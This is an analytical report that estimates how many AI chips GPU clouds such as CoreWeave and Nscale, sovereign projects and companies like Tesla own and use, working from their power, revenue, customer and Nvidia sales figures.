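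Active power can overstate how much computing power a company has running, because it includes electricity for machines that aren't in use yet. Installing the machines and getting the customer to accept them may take weeks. This delay is the likeliest reason that CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt fell by 11 percent in a year. In the third quarter of 2025, when it averaged about 530 MW of active power, its revenue was $1.36 billion, or about $2.6 million per MW, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*. A year later it averaged about 1.6 GW and its revenue was $3.66 billion, or $2.3 million per MW. Revenue per megawatt fell even though, as Global Data Center Hub reports, managers said they had raised prices by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. Long contracts signed at older prices might explain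 part of the drop.

The two corrections roughly cancel. If 11 percent of the 1.7 GW still had no machines, about 1.5 GW was in use. The first 850 MW would hold the 781,000 H100e from the end of 2025, and the rest, at the 2025 rate of about 1,090 per MW, would add about 720,000, which again gives a total of 1.5 million.

Retirements probably have little effect on this. CoreWeave's managers said Hopper GPUs and even the older Ampere generation were renting for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, so the company has little reason to scrap them.

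CoreWeave also owns more than it runs. It took early delivery of some equipment, and its capital spending for the quarter was $14.5 billion. At about $39 million per MW, Epoch AI's cost estimate for Sines, the 200 MW that CoreWeave switched on would have cost roughly $8 billion. If the other $6.5 billion had all bought finished capacity, CoreWeave would have had nearly 200,000 more H100e in storage or half installed, but some of that money went to sites that will open later. CoreWeave therefore probably owned between 1.5 and 1.7 million H100e at the end of September.

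### Power under contract

CoreWeave had over 4.6 GW of contracted power on the same date, including the 1.7 GW already running. It had signed for the other 2.9 GW with utilities and data-center developers but couldn't use it yet. Counting all 4.6 GW as working capacity would give CoreWeave about 4 million H100e, two and a half times the actual amount.

The same mistake would be far larger with Nscale, a London company that filed to list its shares in New York in September 2026. It reported 1.37 GW of "active and contracted" capacity as of August 31, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). About 55 MW of that was running, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), which relays a report on Nscale's prospectus by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Nscale had 25,000 GPUs at five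 sites in August. Its updated prospectus in November listed 50,000 at seven sites but didn't give their combined power use.

| Company and date | Active power | Active and contracted | Share running | H100e running, at 864 per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% | 510,000 |
| CoreWeave, June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 41% | 1.3 million |
| CoreWeave, September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 37% | 1.5 million |
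| Nscale, August 2026 | 55 MW | 1.37 GW | 4% | 48,000 |
| Nscale, November 2026 | about 110 MW (inferred from GPUs) | 1.37 GW | 8% | 95,000 |

Nscale's GPU count provides a check on the ratio. In August it had 2,200 watts per GPU, about right for Blackwells. Nscale's 32,000 H100e at Sines are equivalent to about 12,800 Blackwells. If its other 12,200 GPUs were Hoppers, it had a total of about 44,000 H100e, and if they were Blackwells too, about 62,000. The ratio gives 48,000, which is within that range. Assuming that the 25,000 GPUs it added by November were Blackwells, it then had between 107,000 and 125,000 H100e, slightly more than the ratio gives. A few of its GPUs may be more powerful than Blackwells, since Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reports that Nscale has switched on its first Vera Rubin servers.

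Nscale's revenue also fits a fleet of this size. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $140.6 million for the first half of 2026. At the rental prices and usage that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave, earning that much would take an average of about 13,000 Blackwell or 20,000 Hopper GPUs, which is plausible for a company that had 25,000 GPUs by the end of August.

News reports often mix capacity in use with capacity that isn't yet in use. In August, The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* said the company had 831 MW "today" and about 25,000 chips running. That would be 33,000 watts per chip, so most of the 831 MW can't have been in use. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nscale had deployed 25,000 GPUs and had "another" 461,000 active and contracted. But the 461,000 already includes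 the 25,000, because deployed GPUs are counted as active, and ServerNews gives 461,000 as the full planned number.

Much of this capacity could arrive late or not at all. Nscale had no committed financing for its largest project, a campus in West Virginia for Anthropic, and ServerNews notes that Anthropic may be able to cancel without penalty if Nscale misses its deadlines. DCD reports that Microsoft pulled out of a delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex, where it would have been the anchor tenant.

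In September 2025, CoreWeave had 2.3 GW of power under contract that wasn't yet running. Over the next year it switched on 1.1 GW, a little under half as much. It was also signing new contracts faster than it could start up old ones. In the third quarter of 2026, it added more than 900 MW of contracted power but only about 200 MW of active power. More than 1.3 GW of its contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, and CoreWeave doesn't say how much of that is active.

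Contracted power is a poor guide to what GPU clouds own today, but it matters for an exemption written now and used in 2028. The planned expansion at Sines would add about 2,200 H100e per megawatt. If CoreWeave filled its remaining 2.9 GW with equally efficient chips, it would add over 6 million H100e, more than the whole mid-tier had at the end of 2025. The rest of the world's compute would also have grown by then, so CoreWeave's share might rise much less than its chip count.

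### Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe

One industry analyst groups Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe with CoreWeave as "neocloud giants". Epoch AI thinks all three are far smaller than CoreWeave, but it doesn't give megawatts or chip counts for any of them.

When a company's electrical power is unknown, the rental prices that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave can be used to estimate its number of chips from its revenue. A Hopper rented at $2 an hour for 80 percent of the year earns about $14,000, and a Blackwell at $3 earns about $21,000. So $1 billion of annual revenue would require about 71,000 Hoppers, or about 48,000 Blackwells with the computing power of 119,000 H100e. If Nebius or Lambda had a fifth of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, it would have averaged roughly 70,000 to 120,000 H100e over the year.

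That method works less well for 2026. CoreWeave has raised its prices, so a dollar of revenue now represents less computing, at least under newly signed contracts. Using 2025 prices would overestimate the fleet of a cloud that rents mostly by the hour or month. A company's active power is a better guide where it is available, and each 100 MW would suggest about 86,000 H100e.

Crusoe's compute is harder to estimate because the company also builds data centers for others. It owns or partly owns the Abilene site, but Oracle is reportedly buying all of the compute there. Counting that site's 590 MW as Crusoe's would move about 510,000 H100e from a hyperscaler to the mid-tier. Epoch AI says figures for the compute Crusoe wholly owns are not easily available.

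If CoreWeave's claim about the next 15 neoclouds is right, all three belong to a group that had less than 850,000 H100e in total at the end of 2025.

### Former miners, regional clouds and rental marketplaces

Bitcoin miners have been a major source of new GPU clouds. Nscale, for example, grew out of Arkon Energy, a mining company in Melbourne, according to The Next Web. Miners already have land with a working connection to the electricity grid, which can take a new developer years to get. Their mining machines are useless for AI because the chips can do only the one calculation that Bitcoin requires.

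A cryptocurrency miner that has moved into AI doesn't necessarily own any AI chips. Core Scientific, one of the largest, mostly turned to housing other companies' equipment. Sacra's *Securing 1.2 GW Power Capacity* reports that in 2024 Core Scientific had 1.2 GW of contracted power and said it could deliver nearly 500 MW for high-performance computing. At 864 H100e per MW, 500 MW would support about 430,000 H100e. But CoreWeave rents space from Core Scientific, and when it proposed to buy the company, it expected to save more than $10 billion in future rent. The chips in that space belong to CoreWeave and are already in its total, so adding the power of miners to that of GPU clouds would count them twice.

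Most regional clouds are too small to get this kind of attention. An operator with 20,000 H100e might have 8,000 Blackwells drawing about 17 MW, which it could house in part of a rented building. It may have no listed shares, and so no duty to publish its power or revenue. Larger clouds can be obscure too. Megaspeed in Singapore had several times as much compute at its sites as Nscale had running in August 2026, and it became widely known because of a smuggling investigation.

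Rental marketplaces are websites where owners of GPUs rent them to strangers, usually by the hour. The marketplace takes a share of the rent and may own no chips. The machines can belong to regional clouds or former miners with spare capacity, and some belong to individuals with a few gaming cards. Listing 10,000 GPUs on a marketplace adds nothing to the world's stock. A count of GPUs by owner already includes those of the clouds and former miners, and the mid-tier excludes those of individuals.

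Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud division reportedly rents its computing capacity from Oracle and neoclouds. Epoch knows of no large cluster that Nvidia owns.

These figures give only a wide range for the compute that GPU clouds had at the end of 2025. Based on CoreWeave's claim, it and the next 15 clouds together had at most 1.7 million H100e, or between 8 and 9 percent of the world's compute. Another 1.8 million H100e had no identified owner. If half of those were also in GPU clouds, the total was about 2.6 million (13 percent), and if all of them were, it was 3.5 million (17 percent). The last figure is certainly too high, because companies, laboratories and universities bought some of those chips for themselves.

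### Sovereign AI

Some of those unidentified chips belong to sovereign AI projects, which accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI describes "sovereign AI" as a marketing term without a clear definition. It can't rule out that Nvidia's figure includes some hyperscaler data centers abroad, though the countries Nvidia lists make a large overlap unlikely.

Sovereign projects received at most about 1.5 million H100e in 2025, which is more than CoreWeave owned. GPU clouds own many of those chips, so the total for GPU clouds already includes them.

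The "sovereign" label would be of little use to a regulator, as the case of Nscale shows. Nvidia lists the United Kingdom among the main locations of its sovereign customers. If Nvidia counts Nscale, a British company, as one of them, the category includes chips that Nscale keeps in Portugal for Microsoft to use. A pause that exempted sovereign AI to respect national independence would then also exempt part of the operations of Microsoft, an American hyperscaler.

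### Land, buildings and chips

At Sines, Start Campus owns the land and building, and Nscale owns the chips. Such arrangements are common among GPU cloud companies. Four of the five data centers that Nscale had running in September were colocation sites, where several organizations keep their equipment in one building.

| Site | Land and building | Chips | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe and Blue Owl, at least in part | Oracle | OpenAI |
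| Sines, Portugal | Start Campus | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Core Scientific's converted mines | Core Scientific | CoreWeave and other tenants | the tenants' customers |
| Monarch, West Virginia (planned) | Nscale | Nscale | Anthropic |

A cloud that rents its buildings depends on its landlords to grow. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a developer had fallen behind schedule on a site for CoreWeave. CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital spending from at least $20 billion, the figure it gave the previous quarter, to between $12 billion and $14 billion. The customer agreed to wait, so CoreWeave kept the contract.

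In some projects, the cloud company runs the site but doesn't own the chips. Fluidstack, another neocloud, is developing a data center with Anthropic that appears to be connected to Anthropic's purchase of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI describes the ownership as complicated. If Anthropic owns the chips, they count as a frontier lab's computing power rather than Fluidstack's.

Some loans pay for both the data center and the computing equipment. Nscale announced a loan of up to $1.2 billion to refit a colocation site of up to 40 MW in North Carolina and equip it with GPUs and networking. The maximum loan and capacity work out to $30 million per MW, below the $39 million that Epoch AI's estimate for Sines implies.

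More than one company can stop the same machines to carry out a pause. At Sines, Start Campus, the landlord, could cut the electricity, and Nscale, its tenant, could shut down the servers itself. But the landlord may not know how many chips its tenants have, and it can't tell from the power meter who is using them. An official who started with property records would find Start Campus but would still have to ask whose servers were inside.

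Nvidia sells to several of these companies and also has a financial interest in them. According to Epoch AI, it invests in neoclouds so that a few hyperscalers don't dominate its customer base. Rijo reports that it will hold a special class of non-voting shares in Nscale, and Deutscher adds that it is to receive at least $1 billion of Nscale's convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. These investments don't make Nvidia the owner of Nscale's chips, but they mean that the company with the best records of who bought what is also an investor in some of the buyers.

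Lenders have a larger stake, and they could change who owns the chips. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026. Its interest for the quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds had recently been yielding over 16 percent, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. CoreWeave plans to get most of the capital it needs in 2027 from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. If that funding fell through and CoreWeave had to sell its machines, the hyperscalers would have the most cash to buy them, and ownership of over a million H100e could pass out of the mid-tier.

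## Who uses the chips that GPU clouds own

Hyperscalers and frontier labs already use most of the machines that CoreWeave owns. The evidence is in CoreWeave's financial filings, which list every customer that brought in at least 10 percent of its revenue. Smaller clouds publish less, but some depend on the same few customers.

### CoreWeave's largest customers

The quarterly filings identify these customers only by letter. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, gives their shares for three of the quarters below, and Epoch AI gives those for the first quarter of 2026. Multiplying the shares by revenue shows roughly what each customer paid:

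| Quarter | Revenue | Customer A | Customer B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.37 billion | 67% ($915 million) | under 10% | 33%, including B |
| January to March 2026 | $2.08 billion | 45% ($935 million) | 20% ($416 million) | 35% ($727 million) |
| April to June 2026 | $2.58 billion | 36% ($927 million) | 26% ($670 million) | 38% ($979 million) |
| July to September 2026 | $3.66 billion | 24% ($879 million) | 30% ($1.10 billion) | 46% ($1.68 billion) |

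In 2025, Customer A was Microsoft. CoreWeave's annual report, as quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, names Microsoft as the source of about 67 percent of that year's revenue. (Epoch AI gives 72 percent, which fits the first half of the year better than the whole.)

The dollar amounts suggest that the 67 percent and the 24 percent refer to the same customer, though Sean doesn't treat them that way and warns that CoreWeave can reassign its customer letters from one period to the next. Customer A paid about $0.9 billion in each of the four quarters, and Microsoft's share for all of 2025 implies about the same for the quarter missing from the table. A long contract for a fixed amount of capacity would produce this pattern. Microsoft's share probably fell because CoreWeave grew while Microsoft kept renting about as much as before.

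Epoch AI thinks Customer B was almost certainly OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. B's three quarterly payments add up to 26 percent of nine-month revenue, the same share CoreWeave reported for B over the whole period, so B was probably one company all year. Its payments also fit OpenAI's contracts. CoreWeave (2025) announced a new OpenAI deal worth up to $6.5 billion in its results for the third quarter of 2025, raising OpenAI's total commitments to as much as $22.4 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that total would be $1.1 billion a quarter, the same amount B paid in the latest quarter.

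CoreWeave attributed about 90 percent of its revenue growth over the past year to existing customers. Since Microsoft's payments hardly changed, customer B must account for at least $960 million of the $2.3 billion increase.

### What is left for everyone else

Not all of the 46 percent that came from other customers is from start-ups and ordinary firms. Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave in September 2025 worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year, and another in April 2026. Anthropic also became a customer that April. If A and B are Microsoft and OpenAI, neither Meta nor Anthropic can have paid as much as 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the latest quarter. In that case, CoreWeave was probably still delivering the capacity in Meta's first contract, because at the full rate that contract alone would bring in about $575 million a quarter, or 16 percent of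 revenue.

Smaller customers provided about 26 percent of CoreWeave's revenue if Meta and Anthropic each paid just under 10 percent of it, and close to 46 percent if those two paid almost nothing. The share could be below 26 percent if CoreWeave has other large technology companies or labs as customers, each paying less than 10 percent.

Smaller customers would have between 390,000 and 690,000 H100e if these shares applied to the 1.5 million H100e that CoreWeave had running at the end of September. This assumes that every customer got the same amount of computing per dollar, which is only roughly true. Microsoft's older contracts probably include many Hoppers, which cost more per unit of computing than Blackwells. On the other hand, small customers that signed after this year's price increases pay more for the same chip.

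The smaller customers are varied. CoreWeave (2026) lists the machinery maker Caterpillar, the engineering software company Bentley Systems, the writing-assistant company Grammarly, the data company Databricks and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. It also lists Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that belongs to a hyperscaler, Google's parent Alphabet.

Few of these customers rent by the hour. Sean reports that 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter came from customers that had committed to buy capacity. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported in August that the company had no more capacity to sell in the near term. A university that wanted a few hundred GPUs for a month would have had trouble getting them from CoreWeave.

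### Contracts for capacity that doesn't exist yet

CoreWeave's revenue shows who is using its machines now, while its backlog shows who has reserved future use, much of it on machines that CoreWeave hasn't installed. The backlog is the revenue CoreWeave expects from signed contracts if it delivers the capacity. At the end of June 2026, it was $104 billion, about ten years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

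According to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*, 40 percent of this backlog falls due within two years. That would be about $21 billion a year, compared with the $13 billion to $13.3 billion that CoreWeave now forecasts for 2026, as Wheatley reports. CoreWeave can earn the money only if it keeps building at about its present speed.

CoreWeave's backlog looks much less concentrated than it used to. The company's *2025 Annual Report* states that a single customer accounted for 85 percent of it at the start of 2025, but no customer accounted for more than 35 percent at the end of the year. However, much of the new business came from other very large companies.

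A rough calculation for September 2025, when the backlog was $55.6 billion, shows how much they had reserved:

- OpenAI's commitments of up to $22.4 billion would have been 40 percent of the backlog. Alpha Spread, which summarized CoreWeave's call with investors, reports that the 35 percent ceiling already held at that date, so OpenAI's part was at most $19.5 billion. CoreWeave evidently didn't count the full "up to" amount.
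- Meta's contract was worth up to $14.2 billion.
- The customer with 85 percent at the start of the year was presumably Microsoft. Its part was then about $12.8 billion, and it paid about $2.5 billion over the next nine months, which leaves $10.3 billion if it signed nothing new.

Together these come to $44 billion, or 79 percent of the backlog, leaving about a fifth for everyone else. In the same quarter, customers other than Microsoft supplied a third of CoreWeave's revenue. Smaller customers may therefore get a smaller share of the machines CoreWeave builds next than they have of its current ones. However, this calculation is a year old, and CoreWeave's backlog has nearly doubled since.

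### Nebius and Nscale

Nebius signed a contract with Meta in late 2025 that Epoch AI puts at $3 billion over five years, or $600 million a year. Sean reports that a single customer supplied 33 percent of Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nebius doesn't name that customer, which could be Meta.

Nscale depended even more heavily on one tenant, Microsoft. In August 2026, the Sines site, which Microsoft uses, had 32,000 of the 44,000 to 62,000 H100e that Nscale was running, or between half and three-quarters of its computing power. Nscale's planned West Virginia campus is for another tenant, Anthropic.

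### Epoch AI's count by user

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, AI Chip Users, alongside its older AI Chip Owners. The new set covers what five frontier labs use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025:

| Lab | Million H100e used | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own power figures |
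| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its data centers near Memphis |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips with the same kind of calculation it used for CoreWeave. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100e from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

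Epoch AI had to base its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a motive to make its competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

The DeepMind figure involves the most guesswork. Google said that about half of its AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35 percent of the cloud half, through business customers who use them, and 57 percent of the rest:

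0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, 46 percent of which is 1.58 million. Meta's lab gets a similar share of the company's chips because Meta uses many of the others to choose which posts and ads people see.

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running worldwide, or 12 million if chips take six months to install instead of three. The labs' share was therefore between 38 and 51 percent, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably under half.

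Subtracting one count from the other doesn't show how many chips independent users have running, because AI Chip Owners mostly counts chips sold, while AI Chip Users counts chips that are running. AI Chip Users also covers only five labs and doesn't break down use by everyone else, from Amazon's own researchers to university departments.

Some use is hard to assign to a single company, even in principle. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total, and including them could raise it by up to about 25 percent.

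### The same machines in both counts

The chips that CoreWeave rents to OpenAI show how the two counts differ. If Customer B is OpenAI, it paid CoreWeave at a rate of about $4.39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cites prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for long contracts. At the middle of that range:

$4.39 billion ÷ ($1.45 × 8,760 hours) = about 346,000 H100e

CoreWeave owns all 346,000 chips, but OpenAI uses them. They are therefore part of the mid-tier only when chips are counted by owner, and adding CoreWeave's fleet to OpenAI's would count them twice.

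The machines Microsoft rents from CoreWeave are harder to classify. If Microsoft uses them itself, the user count excludes them, because Microsoft isn't one of the five labs. If Microsoft passes some of them on to OpenAI, those count toward OpenAI's total, even though OpenAI has no contract with CoreWeave for them.

A cluster can also change users without changing owners. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis served SpaceX's own lab until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. The deal moved about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX to Anthropic in the count by user but didn't change the count by owner. A list of exempt machines based on who uses them would need updating whenever a large cluster changed users.

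### The mid-tier without its largest tenants

The mid-tier owned 18 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but its share is smaller without the chips it was renting to hyperscalers and frontier labs.

Microsoft accounted for about 60 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, judging by its share of revenue for the first nine months and for the full year. OpenAI probably accounted for another 10 to 20 percent, since it paid CoreWeave under $137 million in the third quarter and about $416 million in the first quarter of 2026. A reasonable guess is that tenants like these used between none and a third of the chips at the next 15 GPU clouds, because Meta's large rental contracts had barely started.

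| End of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Mid-tier, counted by owner | 3.6 |
| CoreWeave's chips used by Microsoft and OpenAI | −0.6 to −0.7 |
| Next 15 clouds' chips used by hyperscalers and labs | 0 to −0.3 |
| **Mid-tier without those chips** | **2.6 to 3.0** |

The remainder is 13 to 15 percent of the world's compute. It includes the 1.8 million H100e that have no identified owner, and nobody has published who uses them. If hyperscalers and labs rented between a third and just over half of them, the independent part of the mid-tier would fall to 10 percent of the world's compute.

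These figures leave out small users that rent from hyperscalers, and there may be many of them. Epoch AI guesses that about 1.1 million H100e of Google's running chips served cloud customers for purposes other than DeepMind's models, although Anthropic was one of those customers.

The labs' share is likely to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's computing power and their share grew by a third each year, they would use about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. They could hardly reach that level without renting much more from GPU clouds.

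## Companies that run their own AI chips

GPU clouds rent most of their chips to others, but a company that buys chips for its own engineers is usually both owner and user, so its fleet is credited to the same company whether compute is counted by owner or by user. These company fleets probably totaled around half a million H100e at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 percent of the world's compute. The estimate is rough, mainly because Nvidia reports its sales to such companies together with its sales to GPU clouds.

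### Why a company buys instead of renting

Some companies can't or don't want to put their data on another company's machines. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (May 2026), Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said that regulation keeps some industries' computing out of public clouds, and that national security can do the same. He added that companies like these often want to buy a complete system and operate it, rather than build one themselves.

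Cost is the other reason, and it depends on how steadily the company uses the chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a rack of Nvidia's GB200 Blackwells, including networking, at under $50,000 per GPU. Suppose the hardware lasts five years, which makes $10,000 a year, and that electricity, space and staff add another $5,000. Renting a Blackwell at $3 an hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave, costs $26,280 for a full year. Owning is cheaper if the company would otherwise rent for more than this share of the hours:

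yearly cost of owning ÷ (hourly rent × 8,760 hours) = 15,000 ÷ 26,280 = 57%

A carmaker that trains driving software day and night is well above the break-even point, while a drug maker that trains one model each spring is far below it and should rent. Nvidia reported in May that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20 percent since January, and if Blackwell rents rose as much, the break-even point would fall to 48 percent. Owners risk their chips losing value when better ones come out, but recently even the much older A100 was renting for nearly 15 percent more.

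The chips can sit in a server room at the company's offices, in a cage (a locked, fenced-off area) in a shared data center, or in a building of their own. The sizes are very different:

| Form | Example | Power for the equipment | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server room | Four servers with eight H100s each | 47 kilowatts | 32 |
| Cage in a shared data center | Ten racks with 72 Blackwells each | 1.5 MW | 1,800 |
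| Dedicated building | Tesla's Cortex 2, in Texas | over 120 MW | about 130,000 |

The first two rows are invented examples. It would take about 4,000 of those server rooms to match Cortex 2.

### Tesla's two clusters

Tesla trains its driving and robot software at its Texas factory, in two clusters called Cortex 1 and Cortex 2. It publishes their capacity, but it changed the unit halfway through 2026:

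| Date | Cortex 1 | Cortex 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | – | – | 120,000 H100e (all training compute) |
| First quarter of 2026 | over 100,000 H100e | over 130,000 H100e, some of it still to come | over 230,000 H100e |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over 90 MW | over 115 MW | over 205 MW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 105 MW | over 120 MW | over 225 MW |
| End of 2026 (planned) | – | – | 400 MW |

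The first figure comes from an investor presentation that Epoch AI cites. The second row comes from Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), which lists Cortex 2 as in "early ramp", a label that includes capacity Tesla expected but didn't have yet. So Tesla probably did not have 230,000 H100e running that spring. Both clusters were in production by the time of Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The latest figures and the 400 MW plan come from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results.

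Dividing the first-quarter capacity by the second-quarter power gives a rough conversion rate:

230,000 H100e ÷ 205 MW = about 1,120 H100e per MW

That is close to what an all-Blackwell cluster should provide. It makes sense for Cortex 2, which is new, but is surprisingly high for the older Cortex 1, because Hopper GPUs provide only about 680 H100e per MW. Tesla may have put many Blackwells into Cortex 1, or it may calculate H100-equivalents more generously than Epoch AI does. Tesla doesn't explain its conversion, and Epoch AI accepts the 120,000 figure as given.

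A capacity of 225 MW equals about 250,000 H100e at Tesla's rate, or about 190,000 at the 864 H100e per MW that Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene campus. Tesla's fleet therefore grew by roughly 60 to 110 percent in a year. The starting point looks about right, because Tesla reported that its computing in Texas, measured in megawatts, more than doubled in the first half of 2026. It so had about 100 MW there at the end of 2025, or at most 115,000 H100e at its own rate.

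At 400 MW, Tesla would have roughly 350,000 to 450,000 H100e. It looks doubtful that Tesla will reach that by the end of the year, because it would have to add 175 MW in one quarter. 苏 reports that Tesla's capital spending in the previous quarter was $4.7 billion, below the about $7.5 billion that analysts had expected.

Tesla may not stay in the mid-tier. It is discussing a merger with SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Elon Musk has called the merger a good idea. The merger would put Tesla's clusters under the owner of a frontier lab. Tesla is also developing its own training chip, Dojo 3, and building a chip plant in Austin. Musk hopes the plant will produce useful chips in volume around the third quarter of 2028. Estimates based on Nvidia's sales would not count those chips.

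Trading firms, drug makers, banks and telecom companies also own clusters, and the same conversions apply to them. A drug maker with 1,000 Blackwells would have about 2,500 H100e, around a hundredth of Tesla's fleet. Two hundred companies with clusters that size would together own half a million H100e. A trading firm with 10,000 H100s would need about 15 MW. Companies that own chips may also rent more. Hudson River Trading, for example, is a CoreWeave customer.

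### An upper limit from Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's closest reporting category to enterprise sales is "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" (ACIE), which covers every data center customer except the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. Its total is therefore an upper limit on companies' purchases of Nvidia chips for their own use.

Converting the revenue into chips requires a price per H100e. Nvidia's data center revenue was $115 billion in the year to January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, so the price was about $43,000 per H100e. The next year, revenue rose to $194 billion while the computing power shipped almost tripled, so the price fell to about $24,000. By the last quarter of 2025 it was $21,000. These prices include networking because Nvidia's data center revenue includes it.

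For 2026, $20,000 is a reasonable guess. It agrees with the price of GB200 racks, since $50,000 buys a GPU worth about 2.5 H100e. It could be as low as $15,000 if the new Vera Rubin systems offer more computing for the money. It could also be as high as $25,000, because Nvidia now expects nearly $20 billion a year from ordinary processors, which add revenue but no H100e. Applied to the revenue that Nvidia and, for the latest quarter, secwatch.observer report, these prices give:

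| Period | ACIE revenue | Price per H100e | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $55 billion | $43,000 | 1.3 |
| Year to January 2026 | $70 billion | $24,000 | 2.9 |
| Nine months to October 2026 | $120 billion | $20,000 | 6.0 (range 4.8 to 8.0) |

The first two years add up to 4.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's figures imply that owners other than the five hyperscalers and xAI had about 4.65 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, including some bought before 2024. The two totals are close, and this time the split between customers comes from Nvidia's own accounts rather than from analysts.

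In the first nine months of 2026, these customers bought more computing power than the whole mid-tier had owned at the start of the year. Many of the chips must still have been in transit or without electricity in October, and some may belong to AI labs that have begun buying their own chips.

### The company that Nvidia moved

These totals leave out one large buyer. When Nvidia first published the split in May, it reported ACIE revenue of $37.4 billion for the quarter to April. In August, it cut that figure to $32.2 billion because it had moved one company into the hyperscale group, citing "a change in their business model". Nvidia didn't name the company. Subtracting the new figures from the old ones shows that the company had spent $29.5 billion in nine quarters.

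SpaceX is a good match for the unnamed company. It was already an AI developer, and it became a cloud company too when it began renting out its Colossus 1 data center in May 2026. At the prices above, the unnamed company's purchases up to October 2025 come to about 550,000 H100e, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of what xAI had running at the end of that year. The prices are rough, so the agreement is partly luck, but no other company is an obvious match.

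The move also explains why hyperscale customers seemed to account for 69 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2025. Without the unnamed company, their share was 59 percent, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the five hyperscalers. The 69 percent figure is therefore no longer a reason to think that Epoch AI's "Other" category is too large. For enterprise fleets, the move takes what is probably a frontier lab out of the upper limit.

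### How much goes to GPU clouds

Nvidia doesn't publish a dollar figure for GPU clouds, but it gave a clue in May. Revenue from AI clouds had more than tripled in a year. Over the same year, quarterly ACIE revenue rose from $16.9 billion to $32.2 billion, an increase of $15.3 billion, leaving out the company that Nvidia moved. If AI clouds spent *C* in the later quarter, they spent less than *C*/3 in the earlier one, so their spending rose by more than two-thirds of *C*. Provided that the other customers didn't cut back:

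⅔ × *C* < $15.3 billion, so *C* < $23 billion

AI clouds therefore bought at most 71 percent of the group's hardware in the quarter to April 2026, and the other customers bought at least $9 billion of it. These limits would be wrong if the other customers reduced their purchases, which could have happened if Nvidia counts Chinese buyers in this group, because export rules had disrupted its sales to them.

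"Everyone else" covers much more than companies with their own clusters, including national laboratories, universities and any sovereign projects that Nvidia doesn't class as AI clouds. Sovereign projects accounted for 15 percent of data center revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $29 billion, equivalent to two-fifths of all ACIE revenue that year. In May, Nvidia reported that sovereign revenue had grown by more than 80 percent in a year. Many of the chips sold for sovereign projects also belong to GPU clouds, so subtracting both sovereign and GPU cloud revenue would count those chips twice.

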